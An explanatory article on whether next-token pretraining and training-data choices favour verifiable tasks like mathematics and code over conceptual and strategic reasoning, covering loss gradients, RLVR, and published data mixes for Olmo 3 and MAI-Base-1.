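# Does pretraining favour checkable tasks over fuzzy ones? How training data shapes which reasoning skills improve

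## How language models are trained, and what makes a task checkable

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more of it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Language models have improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, and more slowly at philosophy, strategy and other work where people have to judge quality for themselves. A common explanation is that late in training, developers reward a model for answers that pass an automatic check. On this view, pretraining, the earlier and usually much larger part of training, does not favour checkable tasks, because the model learns to predict text of every kind.

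### The stages of training

Pretraining starts from a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. The developer feeds it trillions of tokens of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The error at each position, called the loss, is:

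loss = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. If a model assigns the right token a probability of one half, its loss is 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth means a loss of 3 bits. Every token provides this signal, whatever the text is about, and nobody has to label the text because the right answer is the token that comes next.

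The largest model described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. Pretraining took up most of the computing power used to train it.

Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the text. The developers of K2-Horizon trained it on about 1.9 trillion further tokens, which they selected more carefully and weighted towards long documents, reasoning, coding and instruction following. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then mid-trained them on 100 billion, chosen to improve code, mathematics and general-knowledge question answering. Mid-training used about an eighth as much text as pretraining in the first project and under 2% as much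 in the second.

The prediction stages produce a base model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes base models as generally not yet suited to practical applications. If a user types in a question, for example, a base model might continue with more questions, because many web pages list questions one after another. Everything developers do to the model after this is called post-training.

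Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning on examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes this step as further training on a smaller, high-quality set of instructions paired with responses. The model still learns from its prediction errors, but the text it predicts is now a response that somebody considered good, so it learns to imitate such responses.

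In preference training, people, or models used in their place, instead pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called a reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. Scoring the explanation means judging how clear, accurate, complete and helpful it is, and there is no definitive correct answer to compare it with.

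Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checking function, which typically returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and a short program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with 77. For a programming task, the check can be a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on inputs with known outputs. The developer has the model attempt many problems several times each, adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely, and repeats the cycle, sometimes over the same problems hundreds of times. In the simplest setup, the reward depends only on the result, so a response that reaches 77 by faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one that reaches it by sound reasoning.

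RLVR provides far less information per token than next-token prediction. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a model can gain about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit, and a model may have to write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning to get it. At that length, pretraining can provide at least 30,000 times as much information per token, and the gap grows as tasks get longer. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. Learning whether an attempt succeeded nearly always helps with the task, but learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely does.

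Training on a pass-or-fail reward also works only if the model sometimes passes. If every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt earns the same reward and there is nothing to reinforce. This is one reason to look at pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@100 of about 63%, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. A wide gap between the two can mean that the model has an ability it seldom uses, which RLVR might make reliable. However, lucky guesses also raise pass@k when answers are short.

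Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can do more than make existing abilities reliable. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, an essay on how training affects open-ended thinking, cites evidence that base models solve more problems than their RLVR-trained versions when both get many attempts. It adds that other groups report the opposite for longer and better-controlled reinforcement learning. Pass@k is hard to apply outside mathematics and code, because a person or a program has to recognise a good attempt among many.

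These stages often overlap. Developers may alternate between fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR, and they move material from later stages into earlier ones. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and thinking traces (written-out chains of reasoning) into their mid-training data. The K2-Horizon developers included records of AI agents carrying out tasks. When such traces come from models already trained with RLVR, a new base model can pick up some of the effects of RLVR by imitation, before any reinforcement learning of its own. Comparing a base model with its finished version therefore only imperfectly separates what prediction contributed from what rewards contributed.

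### From a formal proof to an argument in ethics

A task is verifiable if its result can be checked reliably and with little effort, using a program, a proof checker or a known answer. It is fuzzy if no such check exists and quality is a matter of judgement. Most tasks fall between the two.

The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

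- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution
- it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse, beyond a bare pass or fail

A formal proof has nearly all of these. The author writes it in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. The result is only pass or fail, but Wei points out that averaging over many examples gives a graded score. People must still judge whether the theorem was worth proving and whether its formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

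A forecast that resolves in a year will have a clear answer, but developers have to wait for it. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of becoming law within a year. When the year ends, everyone will agree on whether it did, but that one outcome is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Separating skill from luck takes many forecasts. Developers can avoid the wait by using questions that have already resolved, if the model's training data ends before the answers came out.

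A research plan is harder to check. Colleagues can spot an infeasible experiment or a missing control, but whether the plan was a good use of two years depends on what it leads to and what the same people would otherwise have done. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on measuring AI progress, describes a common worry that even peer review often cannot establish how much a research idea will matter, which becomes clear only with time.

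An experiment in the same essay suggests that a task can look less checkable than it is. The author asked 12 models, released over three years, to reproduce a published AI safety experiment, and scored each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a check could not have distinguished between them. The result applies only partly to planning new research, because it comes from one task with a known target, and a plan for new research has no published original to compare it with.

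An argument in ethics, such as one that utilitarianism is the correct moral theory, is among the hardest kinds of work to check. No later event will show whether the conclusion is true, and philosophers have no agreed procedure for deciding. People can still judge parts of the work, such as whether the conclusion follows from the premises or whether the author has answered an obvious objection.

Tasks are also hard to check for different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single natural kind. A reader's comment on the post argues that tasks that are merely expensive to check are likely to be automated much sooner than the others. Forecasts are hard to check mostly because checking them takes time and money, but more of either would not produce an answer key for ethical questions.

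A task's place on the scale can also change. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that a good set of tests does the same for much code. Somebody has to prepare these first, so whether a task counts as checkable depends partly on whether people have already done that work.

### Conceptual and strategic reasoning

Two kinds of fuzzy work need definitions of their own. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, define a conceptual question, roughly, by two properties:

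- there is no realistically accessible true answer to compare with, and no widely accepted method for resolving the question
- people can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments

Questions about ethics, free will and consciousness are conceptual, meaning that people don't agree on what would settle them. The question of whether a fast algorithm for factoring large numbers exists is not conceptual, however hard it is, because mathematicians agree on what would settle it. The question of whether a chemical causes cancer is not conceptual either. Many subjects contain both kinds of question. Voting theory, for example, includes the mathematical question of whether a set of conditions on a voting rule is consistent and the conceptual question of which conditions a voting rule ought to meet.

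The second property makes the category narrower than "fuzzy". It excludes writing poetry, for example, because debate is not the main way to write a better poem, even though a poem's quality is a matter of judgement. The property also suggests assessing conceptual reasoning by judging arguments, which is often easier than judging their conclusions. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of expert ratings on this idea. They give the example of an objection that utilitarianism breaks down when utilities are infinite. Someone with no view on utilitarianism can still see that this objection loses nearly all its force against an opponent who defended the theory only for finite cases.

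Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes a similar distinction within research on making AI systems behave as intended. Carlsmith expects empirical work to be harder to evaluate than tasks where a number has to go up, but still manageable, because humanity has a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Humanity's record in philosophy, futurism and some political debate is much weaker.

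Strategic reasoning means choosing plans under uncertainty, where other actors respond and feedback comes late or never. For example, when a government decides whether to restrict an export, its rivals will adapt to whatever it does. Unlike many questions in ethics, a strategic question may have a factual answer about which plan would have worked better, but nobody can observe how the untried plans would have turned out.

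Karpathy's *Verifiability* names three conditions for letting an AI system practise a task: the system must be able to start again, make many attempts, and have each attempt rewarded automatically. Chess meets all three even though it involves an opponent, so the presence of an opponent is not what makes strategy hard to train. A real trade dispute meets none of the conditions. A simulated one could meet them all, but success in it would show good strategy only to the extent that the simulated rivals behaved like real ones.

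### The gap and its possible sources

Models do better relative to human experts on tasks where answers can be checked. The evaluation organisation METR writes in its *June 2026 progress report* that AI agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but do significantly worse on challenges that require strategic judgement or modelling an adversary. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that models are typically worse at tasks with no empirical or mathematical check. Part of the apparent difference could come from measurement. A reader who judges only whether a model's research idea is good enough to use will see no improvement until the ideas reach that standard, even if they have been getting better for several model generations.

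The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves the skills it can reward. Whether pretraining also contributes is three separate questions, which can have different answers.

**Does the prediction objective favour checkable tasks?** The loss formula scores a philosophy essay and a page of algebra by the same rule. This does not guarantee an equal incentive to reason well about both subjects, so the objective could still favour checkable tasks.

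Even with a neutral training objective, the training text can favour checkable tasks. The amount and quality of the philosophy or strategy in the text matter. Cooper and colleagues presume that pretraining data contains both good and bad conceptual reasoning. Learning to predict both does not by itself teach a model to produce good reasoning rather than bad.

A model's skills might favour checkable tasks even if its training objective is neutral and its training text is balanced. For example, it might learn mathematics more readily than ethics because the patterns in mathematical text are more regular. Conversely, training on mathematical text might improve a model's philosophical arguments, an effect called transfer, so its skills could be less lopsided than its training data. Testing these possibilities requires experiments that change the training text and then measure what the model can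 do, since counting tokens only describes the data.

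## The argument from the training objective

The claim that pretraining does not favour checkable tasks rests on a difference between pretraining and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR can only use tasks whose answers can be checked, which rules out a debate about free will. In pretraining, a model practises predicting every word of that debate if it is in the training text.

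Writers on AI tend to make the claim in passing. When Cooper and colleagues introduced their dataset of rated arguments, they expected more powerful base models to be better at philosophy too, though they thought it might take some effort to bring the ability out. Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, observes that larger models are better at nearly everything, including "illegible" skills, roughly those that are hard to pin down or score. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

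1. During pretraining, the loss on each token depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.
2. Neither the loss nor the adjustment that follows from it has a term for whether the text is true or whether anyone could check it.
3. The training text contains conceptual and strategic reasoning as well as mathematics and code.
4. To predict a piece of reasoning well, a model needs some of the skills that went into writing it.

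As a model gets better at predicting text, it gets better at conceptual and strategic reasoning as well as at checkable tasks. Pretraining therefore does not favour checkable tasks, and the gap must come from something else, most likely RLVR.

This conclusion goes further than Cooper and colleagues did. They expected philosophical ability to rise with the power of the base model, which is compatible with mathematical ability rising much faster. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, the LessWrong writer williawa (2026) writes that current models' relative weakness in conceptual reasoning is almost independent of their overall capability. If that is right, a new model could be better than the last one at everything while its philosophical ability still lagged its other abilities by just as much.

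### What the loss formula contains

The mathematics supports the first two premises. In its last step, a language model turns a list of raw scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the loss formula, known as cross-entropy, gives the following, where c is the token that came next:

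L = −ln p_c = −z_c + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Natural logarithms give the loss in nats instead of bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

To decide how to adjust the model, the training algorithm computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. The term −z_c contributes −1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The derivative of the logarithm of the sum is pᵢ. Adding these gives:

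∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − oᵢ

Here oᵢ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The gradient for each token's score is therefore its predicted probability minus oᵢ. The algorithm moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, raising the score of the observed token and lowering the others.

Truth and checkability can affect pretraining only through what people wrote. Suppose a text reads "12 × 12 = 144" and the model gave "144" a probability of 0.25. The loss on that token is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, and the gradient on the token's score is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Both numbers would be the same if the text read "breaking a promise is wrong" and the model gave "wrong" a probability of 0.25. They would also be the same if the text mistakenly read "12 × 12 = 142" and the model gave "142" a probability of 0.25, and the adjustment would then make the wrong answer more probable.

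This equality holds only at the output. The algorithm then works backwards through the network to adjust its parameters, and the adjustments depend on what the network computed to make its prediction, so two errors of the same size can require very different changes. A network that learns a general procedure for multiplication reduces its loss on every multiplication in the corpus, but there may be no comparably short procedure that does the same for every essay about promises. The network can therefore learn one subject much faster than another even though the formula is the same for both.

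The loss also gives every token the same weight, and few tokens depend on reasoning. In a 1,000-token essay about punishment, most tokens follow from grammar, common phrases or the topic. Suppose ten of them depend on following the argument, and a model that doesn't follow it has an extra 2 nats of loss on each. Understanding the argument would reduce the total loss by 20 nats, but the average by only 0.02 nats per token. On a page of worked sums, a much larger share of the tokens are answers, so learning to calculate lowers the average by more. A long mathematical proof in prose may be closer to the essay than to the sums. The share of tokens that depend on reasoning varies with the kind of text, and is only partly related to whether someone can check the reasoning.

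### Settled and contested text

Many contexts recur in a large corpus, sometimes with different continuations. If token i follows a context in a fraction qᵢ of cases, the average loss and the average gradient are:

average loss = −Σᵢ qᵢ ln pᵢ

average gradient = pᵢ − qᵢ

The average gradient reaches zero when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. The remaining loss, −Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ, is the entropy of the continuations, and no model can get a lower average loss without more context.

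If every text in the corpus continues "7 × 8 =" with 56, the lowest possible loss on the answer is zero. But the question of whether free will is compatible with determinism might be followed by "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. The lowest possible loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which a model reaches by giving each answer a probability of 0.5. A model that favours one answer, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, has a higher average loss of about 1.20 nats, even if that answer is correct.

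This can look like a bias towards checkable questions, but checkable questions can be contested too, and people can agree about matters that nobody can check:

| | Nearly all writers agree | Writers split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkable** | 7 × 8 = 56: lowest loss near 0 | A probability puzzle that half of writers get wrong: lowest loss ln 2 |
| **Not checkable** | Cruelty for its own sake is wrong: lowest loss near 0 | Whether free will is compatible with determinism: lowest loss ln 2 |

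The lowest loss a model can reach depends on how much writers agree, so the objective by itself favours questions with agreed answers over contested ones. A model can learn a firm answer about cruelty as easily as one about multiplication, and it can learn to be undecided about a puzzle if writers disagree about it, even when a short computer simulation would give the answer.

In practice, people tend to agree more on checkable questions, because checks tend to end disagreements. Anyone who doubts that 7 × 8 is 56 can count, and writers who get it wrong are usually corrected. No comparable check settles disagreements about free will. A corpus written by people therefore contains more consistent and more accurate answers to checkable questions, and a model that copies the corpus faithfully will be more reliable on them. In this sense, pretraining indirectly favours checkable questions, and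 the bias comes from the people who wrote the text.

Agreement among writers is also weaker evidence of truth when nobody can check the answer. If most writers in a corpus share a moral error, the loss pushes the model towards that error as strongly as it pushes the model towards a correct answer in arithmetic. But a shared arithmetical error would conflict with other text, and a model that had learned to multiply from millions of correct examples would tend to give a different answer.

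Even when a corpus is evenly split between two answers to a question, context can make an author's answer much easier to predict. Suppose the preceding page shows which school of philosophy the author belongs to, and 95% of that school give the same answer about free will. The lowest possible loss on the answer then falls from 0.69 to about 0.20 nats. To get that reduction, the model has to learn which conclusions go with which premises. Working out what a position implies is part of conceptual reasoning. The training objective rewards this even on questions that remain open for centuries, but it provides no comparable reward for working out which position is right.

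### Whether a predictor can reason better than its authors

The fourth premise, that predicting reasoning takes some of the skills of reasoning, is harder to establish than the others. An ideal predictor of human text reproduces what people write, including their mistakes. Suppose a model had worked out how brains give rise to consciousness. Given the words "The explanation of consciousness is", it would still lower its loss by continuing as people do, for instance by saying that the matter is controversial. A prompt that imitates a textbook from 2150 may not help, because existing texts that begin that way are mostly fiction. Fine-tuning does not remove the problem, because the model then imitates the answers of a particular group of writers.

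For much of training, a model's predictions and its knowledge improve together. A model that has learned the capital of Kenya predicts geography texts better than one that hasn't. Eventually, some of the remaining improvement comes from predicting human errors more accurately. With the probability puzzle, a weak model can't solve it, a stronger one can, and a still stronger one can also predict from the first few lines of a forum post whether its author will get it wrong. The strongest model has the most knowledge, but it predicts a wrong answer when the author is likely to give one.

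If people are themselves better at checkable tasks, a model that imitates them will be too. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* reports the view of Wei Dai, who has written on AI and philosophy, that AI capabilities are skewed even more than human ones towards short tasks that are easy to verify. Imitation could explain a skew as large as the human one, but not a larger one. Models lag behind human experts in philosophy and strategy, whereas a perfect imitator of those experts would match them in every subject. The additional skew needs another cause, such as RLVR or a corpus in which most of the people writing about philosophy are not experts.

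Cooper and colleagues describe a failure that could come from imitating what people usually write. Their dataset includes a tongue-in-cheek attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

- "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique in the dataset objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because that premise only reports Aunt Dahlia's belief about Bertie's duty. The moral claim comes in with the second premise, which says that all her beliefs are true and so implies that this one is. Three raters gave the critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and called the supposed mistake in the argument a well-known fallacy.

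Accusing an opponent of slipping an "ought" into the premises is a standard move in debates about facts and values, and a model could learn to expect it without checking whether it fits the case. Cooper and colleagues attribute the failure to the model reaching its verdict without much thought. Showing models worked examples in the prompt made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures, which suggests that the model had some of the ability but wasn't using it. Opus 4 had also been through post-training, so the case can't show whether pretraining or post-training was responsible.

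Ruthenis gives a more general reason to doubt that prediction leads to deep skills. Ruthenis argues that neural networks need far more data than people do to develop an ability, and that they learn something close to the shallowest ability that fits the data. In arithmetic, shallow methods soon fail. Two eight-digit numbers can be paired in about 8 quadrillion ways, more than 500 times the 15.1 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's pretraining. No model could memorize all those sums, so a model that predicts them well must have learned some way of adding. Shallow methods may work much better for an essay on ethics, where a model can rely on stock objections and familiar phrasing.

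The length of training makes this worry somewhat weaker. If following an argument gives even slightly better predictions than recognising its style, a model that sees trillions of tokens has many chances to shift from recognising style to following the argument. Whether it does depends on how much the shift would reduce the loss and how hard it is to learn to follow arguments, and we can't determine either from the formula.

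#### When prediction is harder than writing

Some text is much harder to predict than it was to write. For example, each line of a list might give a product followed by its two prime factors, such as "8,633 = 89 × 97". The author picked two primes and multiplied them, but a model predicting from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. A computer can easily multiply primes of several hundred digits, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. The results section of a scientific paper is hard to predict for a similar reason, because the researchers learned the result from their experiment and the model has to predict it beforehand. Authors may also spend days revising a paragraph, whereas the model has a fixed amount of computation for each token.

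These examples show that the difficulty of predicting text isn't limited by the intelligence of the people who wrote it. They don't show that training brings a model close to the best possible predictions, because a task can have almost unlimited difficulty and still teach a model little beyond its easy parts. For example, a model can learn that the prime factors of a large number are odd and have a certain length, then stop improving because the next step is too difficult. The model has limited computing power, and training tends to improve it where improvement is easiest.

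It also matters for the neutrality argument that in each of these examples, something outside the author's mind determines what comes next, either a fact about numbers or the outcome of an experiment. A model that predicts such text better than any person could has learned something about the world that people did not know. But what comes next in an essay on ethics depends mainly on what its author thinks, so a model could become superhumanly good at predicting the essay, including the author's mistakes, without becoming better at ethics than the author was.

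Strategy falls between the two. Newspapers and histories record which campaigns failed and which companies went bankrupt, so predicting their text partly means predicting how plans turn out, though only the plans that somebody tried. Philosophical writing has a weaker outside influence, which comes from other philosophers. When a reviewer's objection follows a flawed argument, a model that spots the flaw can predict the objection better. The signal is only as good as the reviewer, but it lets a model learn from people more careful than the original author.

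A model can also outperform individual writers by combining their answers. Suppose that on each of many two-choice questions, 60% of writers give the correct answer, and the model learns to give that answer a probability of 0.6. If it picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, it is right 60% of the time, like a typical writer, but if it always picks the more probable answer, it is right every time. This works when most writers are right and they don't all make the same mistakes. On a contested question in ethics, there is little reason to assume that the majority is right, and writers who have read the same books may share the same mistakes.

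Labels in the text can help in a similar way. If records of chess games list the winner before the moves, a model can learn how winners' moves differ from losers' moves. Prompting it with a record that lists White as the winner can then produce stronger moves for White. The chess label is a fact about the game, whereas the equivalent label for a philosophy essay might be a prize or a famous journal, which reflects what other people thought of the essay.

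How much this matters depends on how models produce their best reasoning. A model might reason well about the world in order to predict what a person would write. Or it might predict, step by step, what a person would write, and so reach correct conclusions for the same reasons the person would. A rough test is to ask a model how a news story will end, then ask it to predict how a careful person would think aloud about the same story. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from reproducing human steps of thought. Reproducing these steps could work for philosophy and strategy as well as for mathematics, but only where people have written them down.

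### Thinking that people do not write down

People often publish strategic decisions without the thinking behind them. A government that restricts an export will state an official reason, but the discussion of what its rivals might do, which alternatives ministers rejected and what they would accept in return usually stays private. The problem is less obvious in philosophy. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* argues that much of the value in philosophy lies in how people frame questions, and that little of this is available online. A philosopher may spend months realising that a question rests on a confusion and then publish only the improved question.

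The objective gives a model some reason to reconstruct missing thoughts, as far as they help it to predict the text:

p(text) = Σ p(thought) × p(text | thought)

The sum runs over the thoughts that could have led to the text. Suppose the government either wants to restrict the export permanently or plans to trade the restriction away in negotiations. If it would issue the same statement in both cases, p(text | thought) is the same for both. The model's loss on the statement is then the same however it divides probability between the two motives, so training on this text cannot teach the model which motive is more likely. Training on later text might, if a minister's memoir describes the decision or a report shows that the government dropped the restriction in exchange for a concession. But such records exist for only some decisions, and memoirists have reasons to make their own decisions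 look wise.

Published proofs, too, seldom include the failed attempts or explain how their authors chose the problem. But a competent reader can usually fill in a missing step and check that it connects the lines before and after it. Developers can have a model write many versions of the missing reasoning and keep those that reach a known answer, but they can't filter the private thinking behind a trade dispute this way.

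This is a fact about the text, not the loss formula, so someone defending the neutrality argument could accept it. But it limits what follows from the argument, because giving published strategy documents more weight in the training mix would not supply thinking that none of them contain.

Researchers have proposed a way for models to supply some missing thoughts themselves during pretraining. The model writes a short chain of thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text, and the reward depends on how much the thought helped:

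reward = ln p(next token | text, thought) − ln p(next token | text)

The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the thought. If the thought raises the probability of the next token from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. Computing this reward requires no answer key, so the method can use an essay as easily as a page of algebra. But the reward measures only how well the model predicts the author's words, so on the export statement, a correct guess about the government's private motive would get no more reward than an incorrect one.

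### How often each stage grades the model

People who think pretraining does the most to shape a model sometimes count how often training gives feedback, rather than how many bits of information it provides. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, and reinforcement learning perhaps once every thousand tokens. The second figure is a guess for common tasks, and it is too low for long ones.

If pretraining provides one graded event per token and reinforcement learning provides one per 1,000 tokens, using the same number of tokens for each would give pretraining about 99.9% of the events. For the two to provide equally many events, reinforcement learning would need about 99.9% of all tokens (f/1,000 = 1 − f, where f is its share). With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1 trillion of reinforcement learning, pretraining would provide 10 trillion events and reinforcement learning would provide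 1 billion.

This imbalance makes it plausible that models get most of their concepts from prediction. Before language models, reinforcement learning had achieved little in rich, open-ended settings, partly because a system that starts with random actions rarely does anything worth rewarding. A pretrained model already has concepts, and a few rewards may be enough to change how it uses them.

However, the number of events is a poor measure of how much each stage changes a model's behaviour. A single reward affects the probabilities of all the tokens in an attempt. Successive rewards can also keep pushing in the same direction, while the adjustments from prediction often cancel out. For example, a model may have learned to give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each on the evenly split question about free will. A text that answers "yes" then raises the score for "yes", and one that answers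 "no" lowers it by the same amount. On average, a million such adjustments leave the model where it was, while a thousand rewards for the same habit could change it noticeably.

The count also does not show that pretraining is neutral, because it leaves out what the events are about. The loss formula treats every token alike, but if mathematics and code made up 10% of a corpus and moral philosophy 0.1%, the model would get a hundred times as much practice at predicting mathematics and code as moral philosophy.

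## What goes into the training data, and who chooses it

The developers of a language model choose which documents to collect for pretraining, which to discard and how often to repeat the rest. Any of these choices can favour checkable subjects.

### The pretraining mix

Two developers have published detailed figures for recent models. Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released the training data along with the model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, covers a commercial reasoning model and its base model, MAI-Base-1. Their pretraining data breaks down as follows, with tokens in trillions:

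| Kind of text | Olmo 3 | MAI-Base-1 |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 4.51 (76.1%) | 4.5 (14.9%) |
| Code | 0.41 (6.9%) | 16.4 (54.6%) |
| Mathematics | 0.15 (2.6%) | 1.6 (5.4%) |
| Other science, technology and engineering | no separate category | 4.7 (15.8%) |
| PDFs | 0.81 (13.6%) | 1.4 (4.7%) |
| Books, journals, papers and reference works | 0.05 (0.9%) | 0.9 (3.1%) |
| Other languages | none | 0.5 (1.6%) |
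| **Total** | **5.93** | **30.0** |

Both models were trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text. The shares differ so much because Microsoft AI added far more of everything else, including nearly three times as many tokens of code as Olmo 3's entire corpus contains.

The categories don't match exactly. A web page about physics counts as web text for Olmo 3 but as science for MAI-Base-1. Scientific text also isn't always checkable. For example, a program could check few of the sentences in a chapter on the evolution of birds.

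Both developers wanted more mathematics than they had, so they repeated it, while leaving much of their web text unused. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had 8.14 trillion tokens of web text and used just over half. They had only 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and repeated them to reach 152 billion, so each page appeared about 4.5 times on average. For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI repeated its mathematics 5.3 times on average and used about half of its general web text. On average, each available token of mathematics was therefore used about eight times as often as one of general web text in Olmo 3, and nearly ten times as often in MAI-Base-1.

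NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mix between these two. Web text made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, or about 46% overall. These figures include web pages that language models had rewritten.

### Mid-training and synthetic data

Both developers moved further towards technical subjects in mid-training:

| Kind of text | Olmo 3 (0.1 trillion tokens) | MAI-Base-1 (3.55 trillion tokens) |
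|---|---|---|
| Code | 20% | 55% |
| Mathematics | 19% | 35%, including other science |
| Thinking traces | 8% | none |
| Question-and-answer and instruction data | 20% | none added |
| Web pages and PDFs | 32% | part of the remaining 10% |

Neither mix has a separate share for books. In Olmo 3, the share of mathematics and code rose from under 10% in pretraining to 39% in mid-training. Mid-training may also affect a model more than its token count suggests, because it comes last. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

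About 57% of Olmo 3's mid-training text was synthetic, meaning that language models wrote or rewrote it. For one dataset, the developers took the 7,500 training problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, generated 100 similar problems for each, and had a model write solutions. For another, they generated puzzles that a short program can check, collected thinking traces from OpenAI models, and kept only the traces that reached the right answer. They also used existing traces on the humanities and social sciences, but created new ones only for mathematics, code and checkable puzzles.

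Developers make some synthetic data by turning discussion into questions with a fixed answer. For the largest question-and-answer dataset in Olmo 3's mid-training, a model rewrote posts and comments from academic forums on Reddit as multiple-choice questions. NVIDIA's developers used Canadian court decisions to make questions about whether an appeal was allowed or dismissed, and added written-out reasoning to multiple-choice questions about moral situations. A model trained on this text gets practice in law and ethics, but mostly in picking the accepted answer and less in arguing for an answer that people dispute.

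Other developers add synthetic reasoning data during pretraining itself. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), one synthetic science and reasoning collection, which includes competition-style problems, makes up 5.9% of the first phase after five repeats. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also includes reasoning datasets in pretraining. Ai2 saved such material for later stages, and Microsoft AI used no synthetic text in pretraining or mid-training.

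### How developers choose a mix

Developers can't afford to train a full-sized model on every possible mix, so they experiment on small ones. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method behind Olmo 3's pretraining mix:

1. Divide the text into domains. For web pages, these were 24 topics, such as politics, health and software development.
2. Train many small models, each on a different random mix. For Olmo 3, each had 30 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the largest final model, and saw 3 billion tokens. The developers trained roughly five models per domain.
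3. Test every small model on the same set of tasks.
4. For each task, fit a formula that predicts the score from the mix.
5. Search for the mix with the best predicted average score, without repeating any domain too often.

The winner is usually a mix that none of the small models trained on. The developers then check it on a larger model.

Such small models get nearly every hard problem wrong, so counting correct answers would not separate a good mix from a bad one. The developers instead measure how much probability each model gives to a reference answer:

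bits per byte = −log₂ p(reference answer) / length of the answer in bytes

If a model gives a 20-byte answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, the score is 10/20 = 0.5 bits per byte. Lower is better. The formula fitted to the scores on task i is:

predicted scoreᵢ = cᵢ + exp(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of domain j in the mix, and cᵢ and Aᵢⱼ are estimated from the small models. If Aᵢⱼ is strongly negative, adding text from domain j improves the predicted score on task i.

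The search then minimises the average over all tasks, so the choice of tasks largely determines the mix. Chen and colleagues also counted subtasks separately, such as the programming languages in a coding test, so a coding test in many languages has more influence than a test in one. The method greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software development in Olmo 3's web text. When Ettinger and colleagues optimised for only mathematics, only code or only question answering, they got a different mix each time.

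However, the developers avoided repeating any domain more than about four to seven times, so a shortage of good mathematical text may have kept down the share of mathematical web pages. With 34 billion tokens of these pages and a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens, the repetition limit capped their share at between 2.3% and 4.0%, and the actual share was 2.6%.

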